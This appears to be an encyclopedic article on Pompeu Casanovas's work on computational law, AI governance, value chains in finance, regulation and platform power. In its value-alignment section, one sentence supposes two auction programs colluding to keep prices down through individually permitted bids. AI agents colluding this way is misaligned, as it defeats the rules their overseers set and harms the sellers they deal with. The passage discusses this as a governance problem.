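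Empirical validity counts twice, once by itself and once inside the index, so a widely obeyed but unfair set of rules could score better than it should. A more basic problem is that a good score for the whole system does not show a worker who has lost her job whether the particular rule her employer applied was lawful. In her case, legal theorists who treat validity as a property of individual norms have the stronger argument. Casanovas and his co-authors do say that their validation is not the same as legal validity, so they could reply that they are measuring something else. But then a high score is not enough to make an ecosystem "legal" in the sense that matters to a court.

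The third step is a causal model. The designers map which parts of the system strengthen or weaken others, and by how much, and use the map in simulations. For example, closer monitoring might make workers follow a safety rule more often, but it might also make them resent the rules and comply less later. A diagram can show both effects, but the team would need measurements to predict which is larger, and the 2024 paper contains none. According to the paper, no composite indicator of legal validity exists yet, although Casanovas and Andrea Ciambra presented a draft of one at a workshop in 2013.

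### A worked case from OPTIMAI

The main example is OPTIMAI, an EU project on "zero-defect" manufacturing that ran from January 2021 to June 2024. Its partners make microchips, antennas and lifts. On the production line, sensors and AI software inspect each product. If they detect a defect, the data go through an intermediate layer of software to a "smart contract", a program that runs automatically on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record that is very hard to alter. Each factory has its own private blockchain because the factories do not share their data.

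Engineers describe a smart factory as two feedback loops, one between the machines and the cloud, the other between the supervisors' terminals and the cloud. Casanovas and colleagues want to add a third loop for law. They stress that a smart contract is not automatically a legal contract, so a transaction can be technically valid and still unlawful.

In the 2025 chapter, they discuss an employer's duty not to discriminate against employees, directly or indirectly, on grounds such as sex, age, disability or trade union membership. They present it as an ethical principle, but the wording closely follows the Spanish Workers' Statute, so for a factory in Spain it is also hard law. They argue that nobody can fully code such a duty, though it can be partly formalised for checking.

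Their approach suggests how the example might go, though they do not work it through. If a manager wanted to use the defect records to decide on bonuses, the system could check that each record comes from a known sensor, that nobody has changed it, and that the manager has permission to see it. If the law allows the factory to process the necessary personal data, the system could also compare defect rates between groups of workers. In Hashmi's format, a rule states its conditions, the type of norm, the point in the process where it applies and its legal effect. One such rule could be: if a manager uses defect records to set pay, and the rates for two groups differ by more than an agreed amount, then there is an obligation, at the pay decision, to have a second person review the case.

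The reviewer then has to decide what the difference means. Perhaps the older workers have more defects because they operate the oldest machine. Cutting their bonuses might then be indirect discrimination, even though the manager never considered age. That would depend on whether the employer had a legitimate aim and whether a less harmful way could achieve it. People also have to choose the "agreed amount", and if they set it too high, the reviewer will never see the case.

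### Rules as code and its critics

Advocates of "rules as code" want governments to publish laws in a form that computers can execute directly. This could give everyone with the same facts the same answer, quickly and cheaply. Casanovas quotes the consulting firm Gartner's claim that machine-readable legislation eliminates the room for interpretation. He objects that this would fix the law through "official" interpretations and push lawyers out, but he limits this objection to some versions of the idea.

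Others in this camp have moved towards Casanovas's position. *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (2024) compares law to an algorithm, citing the Code of Hammurabi as an early set of "if-then" statements, but accepts that lawmakers leave many laws vague on purpose. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) makes the same complaint as Casanovas, that computational models neglect the context in which people use words. *A validation process for a legal formalization method* (2023) proposes a formal language close enough to the statute that a lawyer can recover the legal text from it and check the translation. This check would catch many coding errors, but it would not show the lawyer what "or otherwise" means, because the recovered text would contain the same words.

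The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane takes the opposite view in "The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity" (2021). Casanovas replies that his relational view of law does not make it impossible to model ambiguity, and points to successful attempts, though these rely on strong assumptions. But he is closer to Birhane than this reply suggests, since he says in the same essay that the full range of ways in which people react to a rule is "literally not computable" because it involves unknown variables.

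COHUBICOL's *Research Study on Text-Driven Law*, from a European project on computational law, raises a different objection. Lawyers can argue for a point of view that others may contest because legal language is open to more than one reading. On this view, even a perfect model of one reading would leave out something essential. In the spent convictions project, the team's choice of a meaning for "or otherwise" could have affected millions of certificates, and few applicants would have known that anyone had made it. This is what Casanovas dislikes about official interpretations in code. His method needs a way for people to challenge such choices, but so far he and his colleagues have said much more about how to make them than about how to appeal against them.

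Casanovas also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2023 that robots can follow the letter of the law but not its spirit because they lack common sense. This is now a weak reason for keeping people involved, since language models can often explain a rule's purpose and apply the rule to unusual facts. A better reason is that courts and public officials have the authority to decide and must answer for their decisions. On the evidence of the Australian project, dates, sentences and deadlines are good candidates for automation, but people whose decisions can be appealed should settle contested meanings.

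### Evaluation in use

Nobody has yet published an evaluation of the three-step method in use. The 2024 paper calls itself conceptual and says the model "could be tested" in three OPTIMAI pilots, on quality control, augmented reality glasses and digital twins (virtual copies of the production process). The 2025 chapter says the model "is being tested" there but gives no results. It adds that no known legal system could yet operate fully in this way. OPTIMAI had ended by the time the chapter appeared, and its legal reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check which duties the partners formalised or how often a person had to step in.

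*UGAF-ITS* (2026), a governance framework for AI in transport, distinguishes three levels of evaluation: checks of a framework's internal consistency, demonstrations on scenarios, and external validation by independent experts or practitioners. By this standard, the spent convictions prototype demonstrated one part of Casanovas's approach, with real legislation and a real client. The full method has not publicly reached the first level, because the formal rules and metrics needed for a consistency check have not yet been written.

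## IIIA-CSIC, present posts and public positions on AI

In *La cadena de valor ética y jurídica de la inteligencia artificial*, a June 2026 article for a Spanish journal of securities law, Casanovas gives his posts as research professor at IIIA-CSIC, researcher affiliated with IDT-UAB and adjunct professor at La Trobe Law School. It is unclear when he joined IIIA-CSIC, but it was probably between December 2021, when his research professorship at La Trobe ended, and March 2025, when he signed the introduction to his collected essays at the institute in Bellaterra. Some older profiles are out of date, including the one on the research portal of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, which still gives La Trobe as his latest outside post and does not list IIIA-CSIC.

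### Work with Pablo Noriega

Many researchers at IIIA-CSIC work on multi-agent systems, in which several programs act for different people or purposes and have to coordinate. Carles Sierra, the institute's director in 2025, and Ramon López de Mántaras, a critic of describing machines as if they were human, both read long parts of Casanovas's essays before publication. Casanovas's closest partner there is Noriega, who has long built "electronic institutions", online settings where participants can make only certain moves. In an electronic auction, for example, a person or a program can bid only while the lot is open, and the winning bid creates a duty to pay.

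Casanovas, Noriega, de Koker, Hashmi and the La Trobe lawyer Patrick Keyzer edited the proceedings of a workshop on AI governance, ethics and law that ran in Barcelona from 2 November to 19 December 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the workshop, on 30 November. The proceedings, published in 2023, include "Generative AI and the Rule of Law" by Casanovas, Hashmi and Poblet. "Dilemmas in Legal Governance", which Casanovas and Noriega published in 2022, grew out of an invited article for the National Autonomous University of Mexico on regulating highly complex things. Both papers are in the 2025 book in Catalan. In its epilogue, Casanovas admits that he still has no clear answer to the dilemmas of governance and no solution for the biases of generative AI.

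Casanovas and his co-authors published a chapter in April 2026 about programs that act on someone's behalf. They separate delegated autonomy, where a person hands a task to a system, from moral agency, and they do not think governance has to wait until philosophers decide whether a machine can be a moral subject. If a trading program loses a client's savings, for example, a court needs to know who delegated what to the program, but it can leave the program's moral status open.

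### Regulation and innovation

In his October 2025 essay *Sobre la falsa elección entre la regulación y la innovación*, Casanovas reworks the answers he gave in a debate at a summer school in Zaragoza that July. He starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argues that Europe does not have to choose between strict digital rules and innovation. Bradford attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to other causes, such as a divided market and scarce venture capital. She wants the EU to enforce its rules more firmly, because the big American companies cannot do without their European customers.

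Casanovas agrees that the choice is false, but he doubts that enforcement from above will be enough. He writes that the EU is in no position to lecture others after its weak response to American tariffs. He also takes up the lawyer Hans Micklitz's criticism that global industry has spent years writing detailed technical standards, and that the EU is now copying them in a hurry and neglecting the enforceable rules that human rights need. Casanovas would rather build rules from below, in the factories, schools and platforms where people use AI, and let users defend their rights themselves. His most promising example is smart manufacturing, where companies develop standards inside the factory. He also recommends "sandboxes", protected settings in which companies can try out a system under a regulator's supervision. He asks who is innovating and for what purpose, since better weapons are innovations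 too.

Critics of EU regulation reply, with good reason, that strict rules can protect the companies they target. A start-up may have to pay lawyers before it has any customers, while Google already has a legal department. Casanovas cites Vagelis Papakonstantinou, Paul De Hert and Ugo Pagallo, and concedes that zeal for regulation can have the opposite of its intended effect. He quotes Stanford figures according to which the United States produced 40 new AI models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three. The AI Act cannot explain that gap, because it only entered into force in August 2024 and most of its duties applied later, although European data protection law had applied since 2018.

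Rules that companies help to write might well be cheaper to follow, but Casanovas gives no cost figures. Some of his preconditions for regulation are also harder to achieve than the regulation itself. The first is to control the behaviour of the heads of the big technology companies.

### Value that nobody can price

In 1985 the American economist Michael Porter divided a company into its activities, such as production, sales and staff management, to see where each one adds cost or gives an advantage over rivals. He called the result a value chain. The AI Act uses the term to assign duties. Under Article 25, for instance, a distributor that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system can become its legal provider, with all of a provider's duties.

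In *The Artificial Intelligence Value Chain*, Casanovas (2025) describes the value chain as an economic concept that has become a legal one. He argues that it should also cover language, culture, ethics and law, which nobody can price directly but which have a large effect on society. For example, a hospital that pays to make its AI system work well in Catalan may never earn the money back, but its patients benefit. Casanovas submitted the paper in December 2025, after presenting a shorter version at a congress on the Spanish language in Peru.

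In the June 2026 article, Casanovas complains that EU documents use the terms value chain, supply chain, chain of obligations and chain of compliance interchangeably, without defining them. His best example of why this matters is liability. The European Commission had proposed a directive to help people harmed by AI, who often cannot prove which company's mistake caused the damage. The directive would have let courts presume the causal link in some cases unless the defendant disproved it. The Commission dropped the proposal in early 2025, for what Casanovas says were political reasons.

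He favours something close to the joint liability that the legal scholar Philipp Hacker proposed in a study for the European Parliament. The victim could sue the company that used the system, which is usually the easiest to find. Companies further up the chain would also be liable under certain conditions, because that company may be insolvent or the real fault may lie with the developer.

### The proposal for finance

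Casanovas then applies his idea to banks and other financial companies in five steps:

1. The company lists its activities as Porter did and matches each one with its legal duties. Casanovas's table has nine activities and four kinds of obligation: liability, transparency, accountability and explainability. For training a model, the entries include reducing bias, technical documentation and a record of versions.
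2. It treats compliance as a primary activity. Porter classed it as support, but a system that breaks the law cannot go on sale.
3. It handles liability, transparency and explainability together, and keeps documents to prove that it meets all three. This proof is what Casanovas means by accountability.
4. It designs human oversight into every stage, with more of it where the risk is higher. A credit score and an automated investment adviser need different arrangements.
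5. It combines three business strategies from the Delta model of Arnoldo Hax and Dean Wilde at MIT, which are to offer the best product, to solve all of a customer's problems, and to lock customers into a system. In Europe the third would have to become a system of shared standards that lets customers take their data elsewhere.

He divides the financial system into four layers, following the lawyer Carmen Pastor. When an online shop offers a customer payment in instalments and refuses her a moment later, the decision may draw on data from her bank account (open banking) and on the services of a licensed institution (banking as a service). A third company combines these into a product (fintech). The shop, probably the only company involved that the customer has heard of, builds that product into its checkout (embedded finance).

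Casanovas wants the licensed provider's name to stay visible throughout, and he wants the person refused to be able to contest the refusal without having to find out which company's software made it. This is the most useful part of the proposal, because his earlier work on automated compliance offered little to people who wanted to challenge a decision.

In his conclusions, Casanovas treats compliance thresholds and a dashboard of indicators as parts of the model, but lists building both as future work. Eight months earlier, he had named finance as one of the harder fields for this approach because the bank's economic interest usually prevails.

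The word "value" also causes a difficulty. A company can make up for a loss in one activity with a gain in another, but a bank that discriminates against one applicant cannot make up for it by giving everyone else excellent explanations. Casanovas keeps the ethical and legal chain separate from the economic one and wants to coordinate them afterwards, which partly avoids the problem. The problem would return if he combined the indicators into one score without setting a minimum for each right.

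### What programs can and cannot take over

Casanovas writes in the epilogue that we should program ethics and law as far as we can, although doing so completely is neither possible nor desirable. In his view, programs can deal with the form and meaning of sentences, while people have to make sense of the results in a particular situation. He therefore wants to supervise the interaction between people and machines rather than each separately. He adds that this is hard to do.

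Casanovas has good reason to look at how people interact with software, because an app that wears down their attention may pass every software test and its harm only appear in use. He cites James Williams, a former Google engineer who took a doctorate in philosophy and came to think that the industry was designing users, not products. Casanovas also warns against confusing a system's autonomy with self-government, since a program can take steps that nobody planned and still depend on the people who design and run it. López de Mántaras goes further, arguing that systems become more dependent on people as they grow more complex.

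But a regulator also needs something to test before release. A model that can break into company networks is dangerous before anyone has misused it. A court that awards damages needs a person or company to pay them. Human reviewers may also approve hundreds of automated decisions a day without properly examining them. Supervising the interaction is more convincing as an addition to testing the system than as a substitute. In June 2026 Casanovas added that people will need other AI tools to supervise the more autonomous systems, and somebody will have to check those tools as well.

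Some of what he wrote about AI's abilities is already out of date. In March 2025 he wrote that AI had matched experts in complex tasks but not surpassed them. His example was tax law, where a study had found the models' answers acceptable but no better than a specialist's. He thought this might change soon, and in some fields it has. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure for the best models was about an hour, and it has grown quickly since.

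In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That September, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved eleven. The general claim no longer holds, although these results do not show who gives better tax advice.

### Value alignment

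The value alignment problem is how to make AI systems act according to human values. Casanovas credits Stuart Russell with identifying it, and explains "aligned" as "coordinated". He also quotes Russell's warning that nobody knows what goals large language models have acquired in training, and that correcting them with human feedback only relieves some of the worst symptoms.

In 2023, Noriega and three colleagues proposed approaching the problem through online institutions, whose designers can limit what a program does even if nobody can read its goals. In the auction, the platform could refuse any bid above the client's limit. Two programs might still keep prices down through a pattern of individually permitted bids, and somebody has to decide whose values the auction's rules should reflect.

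In June 2026 Casanovas listed the problem among four technical questions that still lack a satisfactory answer. The others are how to extract formal rules from ordinary language, how to combine rule-based AI with generative AI, and how to represent permission in logic, including whether something is allowed merely because no rule forbids it.

### Power in a few companies

Casanovas worries that a handful of companies control what everyone else needs to build AI. He names Nvidia, Intel and AMD for chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud computing. In the June 2026 article, he calls such companies "value chain governors" that act almost like states and can move production to cheaper countries. He also quotes a comparison of Europe's €20 billion plan for five large computing centres with the $60–65 billion that Meta alone planned to invest in 2025.

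One could answer that the market is more open than it looks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that cost much less to build, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run such models. Casanovas mentions DeepSeek and accepts that Chinese competition may make customers less dependent. This argument is stronger for models than for chips and data centres, which a newcomer still has to buy or rent.

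His sharpest criticism is of Alexander Karp, the head of Palantir, a company that sells data analysis to armies and security services. In a 2025 article, "La regimentación tecnológica" ("Technological regimentation"), Casanovas analysed Karp's 2002 Frankfurt doctoral thesis on aggression, jargon and culture. Opponents of Roosevelt's New Deal attacked its laws as "regimentation" in the 1930s, and Casanovas uses the word to criticise technology companies. He thinks Karp has reversed the Frankfurt School's view of violence and now holds that only aggressive behaviour can prevent it. In the October 2025 essay, Casanovas goes further and accuses Karp and the investor Peter Thiel of designing a society ruled by an "oligarchy of knowledge", in which the poor count as a burden.

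Karp would describe his position differently. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska argue that democracies stay safe only if their enemies believe they would lose a war. They say hostile states will build AI weapons in any case, so Western engineers have a duty to help defend their countries and should not leave that work to others while they build shopping apps. One can accept this argument for deterrence without admiring aggression. A thesis can also describe how aggression holds a group together without recommending it.

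Casanovas replies that research on empathy and conflict in humans and other primates has refuted the idea that only aggression prevents violence. That research is relevant to how people get on with each other, but it can hardly show whether one armed state deters another. His point that Palantir profits from the conflicts it warns about is stronger. By his figures, the company's market value rose from $240 billion in February 2025 to $421 billion in late September. The rise is weak evidence, though, because investors were also valuing Palantir's civilian business.

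### Second thoughts about the internet

In the epilogue Casanovas also criticises his earlier work, saying he was too optimistic about what the internet would do for social and political life and underestimated the obstacles facing the Arab Spring. He had high hopes for Ushahidi, a platform on which people map crises from eyewitness reports. He still defends such tools, but they did not give citizens the independence he had expected. After an earthquake or a flood they work only with the state's help, and cooperating with a state that has little democratic tradition can be controversial.

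He had also underestimated governments. He draws on the sociologist Michael Mann, who in 1984 described "infrastructural power", a state's ability to reach into civil society and carry out its decisions across its territory. Casanovas now thinks that globalisation strengthened this power and that states share it with the companies behind the big platforms. The companies first used simple rules to control what their users could do, and governments then began to program taxes, benefits and duties in a similar way.

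He concludes that the emerging society is "simply uncontrolled" and that the available means of controlling it are insufficient. Yet in the October 2025 essay he again cites Ushahidi as an example of responsible innovation and lists trust in citizens' initiative among the preconditions for regulating AI. He does not explain why citizens should succeed more with AI than they did with the earlier platforms.
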